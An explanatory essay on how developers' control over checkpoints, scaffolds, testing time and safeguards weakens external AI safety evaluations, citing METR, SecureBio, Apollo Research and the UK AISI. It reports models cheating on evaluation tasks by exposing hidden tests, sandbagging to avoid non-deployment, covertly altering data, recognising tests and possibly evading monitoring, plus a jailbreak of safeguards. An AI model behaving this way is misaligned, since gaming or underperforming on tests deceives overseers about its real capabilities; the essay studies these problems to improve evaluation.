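# How developers' control over tested models weakens external AI evaluation

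## What an external evaluation takes from the developer

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour by an organisation (the external evaluator) outside the company that trained the model (the developer). Most such tests check for capabilities that could help someone do severe harm, for instance in biology or computer hacking, or for the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or working around restrictions. Developers cite the results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that no law yet required developers to submit to such tests, so an evaluator's access depends on what the developer agrees to.

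The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, a handful of which come up repeatedly. METR, a US nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that nobody gave it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models' knowledge and practical skill in virology and related fields. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking and other hazardous capabilities, as well as developers' safeguards around them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work for the US government.

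### One evaluation from start to finish

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. An external evaluation starts when the developer picks a checkpoint and gives the evaluator access to it. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. Other evaluators have started from less finished versions. OpenAI mentions early checkpoints of its o3 model alongside the launch candidates in its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), and SecureBio worked on two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The deployed model, which is the one people use, is one version of the model together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters and tools. It may be open to the public or in use only inside the company.

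METR accessed Sol through an API, which lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI also supplied a version that METR calls "railfree", a name that suggests safeguards such as refusals or filters were reduced so that evaluators could measure the underlying capability. METR could read the model's raw reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often show outsiders only a summary of this text. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, its own scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

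The developer also sets the dates and budgets for an evaluation. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. METR accepts no pay for its evaluations but accepts free tokens, the units of text in which developers measure model use.

METR then ran its suite of software tasks to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol complicated the estimate by cheating. In some tasks it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of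 these figures robust.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR described an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material but leave conclusions about risk alone, and said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit any publication for written approval and classify the outputs of an unreleased model as OpenAI's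 confidential information. A developer's terms can differ between evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's publications and kept only a right to redact narrow categories, while SecureBio still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

### From a score to a claim

At the end of this process the evaluator can state that the tested model scored S under conditions C. Anyone deciding whether a release is safe needs a different statement, that the deployed model can or cannot do X. Some of the distance between the two is nobody's fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines dangerous capability evaluations as measurements on proxy tasks. Nobody can try out whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators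 check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Even with a good proxy, the step from score to claim needs four assumptions, and the developer has a hand in all of them:

1. The tested model matches the deployed one.
2. Elicitation was adequate.
3. The evaluator saw enough to interpret the behaviour.
4. The model was not tuned to the test.

The tested system has to match the deployed one in its filters and tools as well as its trained model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off, which is the right set-up for finding out what a model knows but a poor one for predicting refusals. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of its filters, and SecureBio said that no clear conclusion could be drawn about how GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment.

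OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a simple example of how elicitation affects results. A model may finish a task when its scaffold tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it with a simpler scaffold. An evaluator who has only the simpler scaffold would wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

Interpreting results is harder, because a wrong answer can come from inability, a refusal, a broken task or sandbagging. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer trained the model to do it or the model does it by itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it had without the warning, and its reasoning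 trace included a statement that it needed to underperform. From the scores alone, it would have appeared weak at mathematics. The set-up was artificial, so the experiment is evidence that models can sandbag but little evidence of how often they do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises a similar problem for tests of conduct, since a model may behave better under test than in use.

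Evaluators also need facts that do not appear in the model's outputs. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from GPT-5, with no risk-critical changes in architecture or training incentives. An outsider cannot observe a model's architecture or training incentives through an API.

A developer can tune a model to a test by accident. If the training data contains test items or their answers, which is called contamination, the model's score rises without any gain in ability. A developer that trains on much of the public web may not know that its data is contaminated. Training could also lower a score if it taught the model to refuse or fail the kind of question in a well-known test.

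Such errors can add up. Suppose that a deployed model would solve 60% of the tasks in a hazardous field, given the best tools and prompts a capable user could bring, and that the developer's safety policy sets the danger threshold at 50%. The evaluator receives an earlier checkpoint, which lowers the score by 8 percentage points. A basic scaffold and a small budget lower it by another 15, to 37%, which is below the threshold.

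60 − 8 − 15 = 37

The evaluator accurately reports a score of 37%, and readers conclude that the model is 13 points below the 50% threshold when it is 10 points above. Testing an earlier checkpoint would alone have lowered the score to 52%, still above the threshold, and weak elicitation alone would have lowered it to 45%. The evaluator sees only the 37% and cannot tell that the score is too low, let alone how much each cause contributed. A cautious evaluator who added 10 points for whatever the test had missed would get 47% and still call the model safe. Real losses would not simply add together, since an earlier checkpoint may also respond differently to a given scaffold.

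The same flaws would have mattered much less if the score had been 55%. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, and a later checkpoint or a better scaffold would probably only have raised the score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on capability, but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has drawn out all that a model can do. They cite GPT-4 Turbo's results on a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of them in the original tests. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

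The success does have to be genuine. OpenAI recalls that METR first measured GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 once human reviewers had removed the successes that involved cheating. A failure also provides some reassurance if the model had its safeguards off, a strong scaffold and more budget than it could make use of. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by humans, an evaluator has to get more out of the model than likely attackers would, but need not find its absolute limit. Evaluators do not always give the model enough budget. When the UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that a developer who argues from a model's inability show a large margin of safety, because later scaffolds may make a harmless-looking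 system dangerous. The 13 points in the invented example would not be a large enough margin.

### Which way the incentive points

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, explains that under their safety frameworks, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must add protections and assess the remaining risk. This work costs money and can delay a release. An evaluator is less likely to find that a model has crossed the threshold when given an early checkpoint, a minimal scaffold or a short testing period.

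The incentive reverses when an evaluation measures usefulness or good behaviour. The developer gains from a high score, so it has good reason to supply its newest checkpoint and best scaffold. Contamination and evaluation awareness also work in its favour. Developer control therefore does not always make models look weaker than they are, and its effect depends on what the score is for. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, a long time horizon on software tasks is both a selling point and a warning sign.

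In tests of behaviour, the cleanest results can be the hardest to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring was catching such conduct and that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide it. A successor with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, since it might have learned to evade detection.

Developers can also select which results to report after testing ends. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that some developers report only results with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. According to the same paper, though, developers make better deployment decisions when they understand their models' capabilities. A developer that gets a falsely low score from an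 evaluator therefore loses a warning it may need.

### Distortion, neglect and constraint

The 23 missing points in the example could come from deliberate distortion, where the developer wants a lower score and so supplies the weaker checkpoint or withholds the better scaffold. They could come from convenient neglect, where nobody planned the gap, but the developer knows about it, could easily close it and leaves it open because it doesn't harm the company. Or they could come from ordinary constraint, where a better test would be a real burden on the developer.

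Charnock and colleagues point out that some forms of deeper access let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture, and that an evaluator who retrains a model or probes its filters learns methods that would help attackers if they leaked. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access. A longer evaluation has to begin earlier, and the model may then change so much before release that the evaluator has effectively tested a different one. METR calls it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

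The score is 37% whichever explanation is true, so telling them apart takes evidence about the developer's decisions. Internal messages showing that staff chose a set-up because it would score lower would establish distortion, and so would a system prompt or training run that taught the model to fail. Neglect would be shown by evidence that an evaluator reported a problem that was easy to fix and the developer left it alone. Constraint is believable when the developer discloses the limit, keeps to it even where a high score would be welcome, and can say what harm lifting it would do. Comparing what outsiders received with what the developer's own testers used also helps. Security may explain why a company keeps the model's weights to itself, but it is a poor explanation for withholding advice on prompts from an evaluator who has already signed a confidentiality agreement.

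The public record is rarely that detailed. When the UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards across many requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. A tight release date, an oversight or a wish to avoid a second bad result could each explain why AISI could not verify it.

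Evaluators have little leverage to press developers for more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its reliance on access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

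## When the tested checkpoint differs from the released model

An evaluator's results apply to the released model only if it is the same as the tested one, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter. Developers often continue working on a model while outsiders test it. By release, they may have trained it further, added filters, connected it to new tools or rewritten its system prompt, and they may keep updating it afterwards under the same name.

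### What can change, and which way scores move

A developer trains a base model on a huge body of text, then post-trains it to follow instructions, use tools, reason at length and refuse harmful requests. Most late changes to the model happen in post-training. Other late changes affect the software and settings around the model. The table shows how each change usually moves a score, compared with a test done before the change.

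| Change after the test | Measured capability | Measured good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Usually higher, though tuning for one use can cost performance in another | Higher or lower, depending on what the training rewards |
| Refusal training | Lower on hazardous tasks, similar on harmless ones | More refusals of harmful requests, sometimes of harmless ones too |
| New system prompt | Higher or lower | Higher or lower, sometimes by a lot |
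| Filters on inputs or outputs | Lower on hazardous tasks | More refusals of harmful requests |
| More tools | Higher | Often lower, since a model that can act has more ways to misbehave |
| Larger reasoning budget | Higher | No consistent direction |
| Later updates | Any of the above | Any of the above |

Refusal training seems to make models little worse at harmless work. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) compared versions of the model with and without the extra safety training that OpenAI gives models for release. Both scored 57–60% on 25 reasoning puzzles from competitions run by trading firms. But models can also refuse harmless requests. According to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card (2025), GPT-4.5 complied with only 31% of the harmless text-and-image requests in one of the company's tests, while o1 complied with 96%.

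A line or two of instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Apollo Research put o1 in scenarios where working covertly against its user would help it reach a goal. The model secretly altered data in 19% of cases when the prompt included an instruction to pursue the goal strongly, and in 6% when the prompt only stated the goal. METR likewise thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A test under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another.

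Updates after release are the easiest change to miss because the model's name often stays the same. OpenAI published the o1 system card on 5 December 2024 and launched an improved o1 on 17 December. According to a footnote, the card does not cover the improved model or any later one. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, recorded another update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, also without a new model name.

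More training, tools and reasoning time tend to make the released model better at dangerous tasks than the tested checkpoint. Refusals and filters tend to make it less useful for those tasks, but only for users who can't get around them. A test would underestimate dangerous capabilities most if it used an early checkpoint that already had its refusal training, because the evaluator would miss both the later gains and some of what the model could already do.

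### Evaluations of unfinished versions

The o1 system card shows unusually clearly which version each tester had, although OpenAI added the section explaining this two weeks after publication. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content and similar behaviour on the version it released on 5 December. External red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) used a near-final checkpoint, as did OpenAI in its own tests for severe risks. METR had an earlier checkpoint.

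The difference mattered because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk rating, with mitigations in place, was medium or lower. The ratings that allowed o1's release came from tests of a version that OpenAI did not release. OpenAI justified this by saying that the base model had stayed the same and that the late changes were incremental improvements in following instructions and formats.

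o1's hacking results cast some doubt on that explanation. OpenAI tested the near-final checkpoint on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The checkpoint solved 13% of the university-level challenges, while the older o1-preview had solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, one of the two skills that OpenAI then improved before releasing o1. The released o1 may well have been better at hacking than the tested checkpoint. The difference probably would not have changed o1's rating, since OpenAI had also rated o1-preview a low cybersecurity risk, but it could have changed the rating of a model closer to a threshold.

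METR's result may also understate what the released model could do. With a scaffold that METR had adapted to it, the early checkpoint performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including some caused by incorrect tool use. The released o1 could have avoided some of those failures by following formats better. METR did not regard its result as a good upper bound on the model's capabilities.

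Readers can easily lose track of which version of a model was tested. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a newsletter post, criticises OpenAI for publishing a system card whose tests were largely not run on o1. Its author rewrote his draft after discovering this, but still assumed that METR had evaluated the final model.

METR had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. It ran what OpenAI described as quick experiments, in a scaffold optimised for o1, and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. METR's measurements put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, which seemed consistent with some internal results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI then ran a final set of automated tests on the model it launched. This was better than relying on the early results alone, but it meant that OpenAI, not an outside evaluator, checked the launched model.

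When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two pre-release checkpoints, but the question-and-answer tests used only the newer one. With OpenAI's biological filters off, several tests clearly showed what the model knew. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, the newer checkpoint refused no questions and scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test.

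The checkpoint still refused requests with the filters off, because OpenAI had trained refusals into the model. This affected its results on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model uses specialised biological software to design a protein with both legitimate and harmful uses. The checkpoint refused often in most of the tasks, and in one task every run contained a refusal. SecureBio calculated a corrected score that excluded all runs containing refusals. GPT-5.5 matched other leading models on this score, but so few runs remained that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions.

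Neither way of counting the refusals is satisfactory. The model would often decline a task, suggest a safer alternative and then do work that met many of the original task's criteria. If an evaluator counts every refusal as a failure, the score may understate what a more persistent user could get from the model. If the evaluator discards the refusals, the remaining results may not be typical. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered in SecureBio's test on human pathogens, but it refused over 90% of the test's questions. To measure GPT-5.5's ability on ABLE, SecureBio would have needed a version with weaker trained refusals as well as no filters.

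Because the filters were missing, SecureBio also could not say how GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment. Its refusal test has 542 prompts, including some that SecureBio thinks a model should answer and others it thinks a model should refuse. Only GPT-5.4 had filters during the test, so the gap between the two models' results would have been in the same direction even if their refusal training were identical. To learn how often GPT-5.5 refuses in use, SecureBio would have had to rerun the prompts on the released model with its filters on.

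OpenAI was more forthcoming with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving METR both the final checkpoint and the "railfree" version. Access to the final checkpoint removed the concern about later training that applied to METR's work on o1 and GPT-4.5. If its name is accurate, the railfree version addressed the problem SecureBio had with ABLE. METR did not specify which version it used for its time-horizon figures, and it ran the tasks in its own scaffold, so the prompts and tools could still differ from those in OpenAI's products. Still, the arrangement shows that a developer can give both versions to an outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

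### A leaderboard entry and a preview

Those early checkpoints probably made models look less capable than they were at release. Two well-known mismatches from April 2025 had the opposite effect, and both involved scores that a developer would want to be high.

LMArena, since renamed Arena, was a website where visitors compared answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. It ranked models by Elo rating. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, its announcement, quoted by Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417. That version ranked second, but the downloadable standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

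The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for style, that version fell only to fifth, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. The ranks also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many models had nearly the same score. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results for the released models.

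In the statement Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. A news report in the AI Incident Database noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and said quality was uneven elsewhere because services were still setting the model up. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why Meta promoted the score of a version it had not released.

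Meta chose which version to enter, and it did use the word "experimental". The record does not establish that it meant to mislead anyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had also tried out private variants on the site just before the launch. Picking the best of many variants can raise a score by itself. Under a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

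OpenAI's o3 is harder to judge because more than one thing changed. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation put the cost per puzzle at about $26 for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher.

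OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize tested the released model and reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's lower figure. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that number because the puzzles a model finishes first tend to be the ones it can solve.

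OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Users could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used, and OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. The foundation never tested a preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from the training data, the reduced computing or the change of model. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell a service that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, but the December figures were still a poor forecast of what o3 would do for its users.

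### When a different version is the right one to test

Although the preview's scores were a poor guide to the released product, they showed that OpenAI had a system that could reach 87.5% four months before it released the full o3 model. People inside a company can use a strong model long before its release, and someone worried about that internal use would learn more from the preview's scores than from the released model's.

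A safeguards-off version is useful for a similar reason. Evaluators can use it to estimate what a user could do after defeating the model's refusals and filters. Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds at a hazardous task in 40% of attempts, and its safeguards block 95% of attempts. Tests of the released version would show a 2% success rate. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the share of blocked attempts to 10%, the rate rises to 36%, although the model itself has not changed.

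0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

An evaluator who had only the 2% figure could not tell this model from one that was simply bad at the task. The second model would be much safer to release, because jailbreaking it would help a user very little.

A public jailbreaking contest gives some support to this reasoning. Contestants got harmful text out of o1 in 6% of attempts, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to o1's answers after a successful jailbreak, rather than to its refusals. Those answers were longer and more detailed, so more of them were severe enough to count as violations. The model's capability therefore affected how severe a safeguard failure was.

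Versions with safeguards off may differ from the released model in more than their safeguards. OpenAI says the research versions of o1 without the extra safety training went through different post-training. Such a version could be worse at using tools, for instance, and so score too low. In one chart of o1's results, OpenAI reported the higher of the two versions' scores on each task. Its safety group also gave the released o1 the same risk ratings as the version without the extra safety training, so o1 got no credit for its safeguards.

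Early testing is meant to leave time to act. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability two months before a release, the developer can strengthen filters, change the training or delay. If the finding comes in the last week, the developer can do little except delay or go ahead anyway. After its work on GPT-4.5, METR suggested that robust assurance might require tests during a model's development, since tests of a finished model support only limited claims about safety. Each later change to the model makes a reassuring result from an early checkpoint less reliable, though a worrying result is likely to remain relevant.

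A sound evaluation would therefore test the final checkpoint in two versions: one with reduced safeguards, to estimate what a determined user could reach, and one with the product's filters, tools and system prompt, to estimate what most users will encounter. SecureBio had less than half of this access for GPT-5.5, while an evaluator with only the released product couldn't properly estimate what a determined user could reach. Testing an earlier checkpoint can provide a useful warning, but can't replace testing either version.

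Evaluators would also need to retest after material changes. More training on hazardous subjects, a new set of tools or a much larger reasoning budget could each give a model an ability that earlier tests found it lacked. After a change to the filters, evaluators would need to retest the filters but not the model's knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute needed to retest GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI changed them in response to the institute's jailbreak, but it could not verify the final configuration.

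### How small is a late change?

Developers argue that most late changes are too small to justify repeating an evaluation. OpenAI said that its earlier results for o1 still applied because it had made only incremental improvements to the same base model. In the *o3-mini System Card*, it said much the same about the red teaming and two of the human persuasion tests, which used a near-final checkpoint. It ran all its other tests on the final model. This seems reasonable, because automated tests are easier to repeat than tests with human participants, which are slow and expensive. If every minor fix required a full evaluation, developers would either stop making late fixes or stop inviting outside evaluators.

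However, an unchanged base model is not strong evidence for this argument. Models learn how to use tools and when to refuse during post-training, and these behaviors often determine scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The two Maverick versions shared a name and, going by Meta's description, differed mainly in how Meta had tuned them for chat, yet voters rated them very differently. A developer could sincerely call a change "incremental" and still miss its effect on a skill that nobody had examined.

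Comparing the two versions on the same tasks would give much better evidence, and using more tasks would make the comparison more precise. Suppose the two versions score about the same overall on 100 tasks but get different results on 10 of them. The 95% margin of error on the difference in their scores is then about ±6 percentage points. With 400 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, it falls to about ±3.

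1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

A re-test on 100 tasks would catch a large jump in ability but could miss a change of 5 points. That precision is enough for a model 20 points below a danger threshold, but not for one 4 points below it. The tasks also have to include the skills the late training targeted. For o1, that would have meant running the hacking challenges again, because OpenAI had already identified instruction-following as the likely reason for the low score.

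A developer could strengthen its case further by disclosing the purpose and amount of the late training and by letting the evaluator choose which tasks to repeat. The evaluator would also need some assurance that the second version was the released model, either from statistical tests of its outputs or from cryptographic proof. These steps need not be a great burden. OpenAI ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and again on the launched model, so it already had most of what it needed to publish a comparison with the checkpoint it had given METR.

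## Limits on testing time, scaffolding and computing budget

An evaluator with the right checkpoint still has to get the model to perform at its best. That takes time, a scaffold that suits the model, and enough computing power for long tasks and repeated attempts. The developer sets the testing dates, usually knows which scaffold works best, and often provides the tokens. If the time, scaffold or computing power is inadequate, the tests may miss a dangerous ability.

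### What evaluators do with their time

Evaluators usually start with tasks they have already run on older models. Rerunning these tasks is quick. Most of the work is finding out whether each result reflects the model or a fault in the test.

Some faults are in the tasks themselves, such as a grader that rejects a correct answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company used a Claude model to compare results across its automated tests of AI research. The comparison revealed grading failures and problems with the format in which the tested model had to submit its work. Anthropic thought these made little difference to its conclusions, partly because it ran every test 30 times and usually reported the best result. An outside evaluator with time for only one run would have less protection against such faults.

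Other failures come from the scaffold. When SecureBio read transcripts of GPT-5.5's attempts at a set of biology tasks, it found that the model reasoned well about biology but made simple mistakes with tools, such as indenting a Python script incorrectly. With more time, an evaluator could change the scaffold so that the model tests its script before submitting it, and then rerun the tasks.

Evaluators also read transcripts to learn why a model failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, and was confident that the model failed them because it lacked the ability, not because the test was faulty. An automated monitor checked 789 of the model's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff also inspected runs by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to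 suit the kind of test.

Closer checks can also lower a score. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic cut one of the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 86.81% to 86.57%. A better detector had found 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended means. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved 8 of them. The correction was tiny, but it shows that such checking can continue after a release.

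Designing new tests takes longest, and it matters most for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said its existing tests could no longer track progress in hacking.

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests, so they rely on public benchmarks and shared prompts. The paper does not rank these losses, but evaluators probably drop new tests first, since these take the most preparation and evaluators can publish without them. They probably drop the tailored scaffold and the reruns next, and then read only a sample of the transcripts. Most of these omissions make the model look weaker than it is, but leaving transcripts unread can make it look stronger, because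 successes it got by cheating stay in the score.

Time limits can also distort tests with human participants. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with a model's help. The group using Opus 4 had two days, and its protocols averaged 8.4 critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group had four days and averaged 5.6, and the Opus 4.6 group had three days and averaged 6.6. The newest model appears less helpful than its predecessor, but its users had a day less. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences in results. All three averages were far from the 1.8 failures it had set as its warning level, so the missing day probably didn't affect its decision.

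### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a secondary source. Its entries for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 match what the developers or evaluators published. The table shows how long an evaluator had access separately from how long it spent working. A dash means the source gives no figure.

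| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 28 August (o1-mini) and 3 September (o1-preview) | Until 9 September | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly within one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
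| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | OpenAI, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | Less than a week | miclchen, Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | From 13 November | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming | miclchen |
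| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January | Preliminary tests only | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | Included about 22 hours of expert conversation | SecureBio |
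| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | – | – | METR |

OpenAI said METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted only working days, but neither explained its count. For Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues give the evaluators' access as one week in one passage and less than a week in another.

The length of an access period can overstate how much time evaluators spent working. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included a weekend, and the 22 hours of conversation came to about one working day for each of its three scientists. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, worked for three weeks, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, leaving OpenAI six days to act on them. Even those three weeks, the longest stretch of work in the table, are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate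 for most evaluations.

The table can't show whether testing windows are getting shorter, because it includes only disclosed durations and the evaluators were doing different jobs.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

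In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in real use. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

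Apollo's refusal to assess the model was more informative than a report that it had found no egregious misalignment, which many readers of the system card would have taken as reassurance. The refusal does not show that Anthropic withheld time on purpose, since the joint summary does not mention Apollo asking for an extension or Anthropic refusing one. Apollo needed time to build scenarios that the model would find harder to recognise, because more days with the same scenarios would not have solved the problem.

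The UK AISI had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no sabotage in its set of tasks. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. It warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident it would not be caught.

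Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of the AISI's interactions, which is hard to reconcile with the high levels that Apollo saw. Different tasks or checkpoints could explain the gap. The model could still often recognise a test. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

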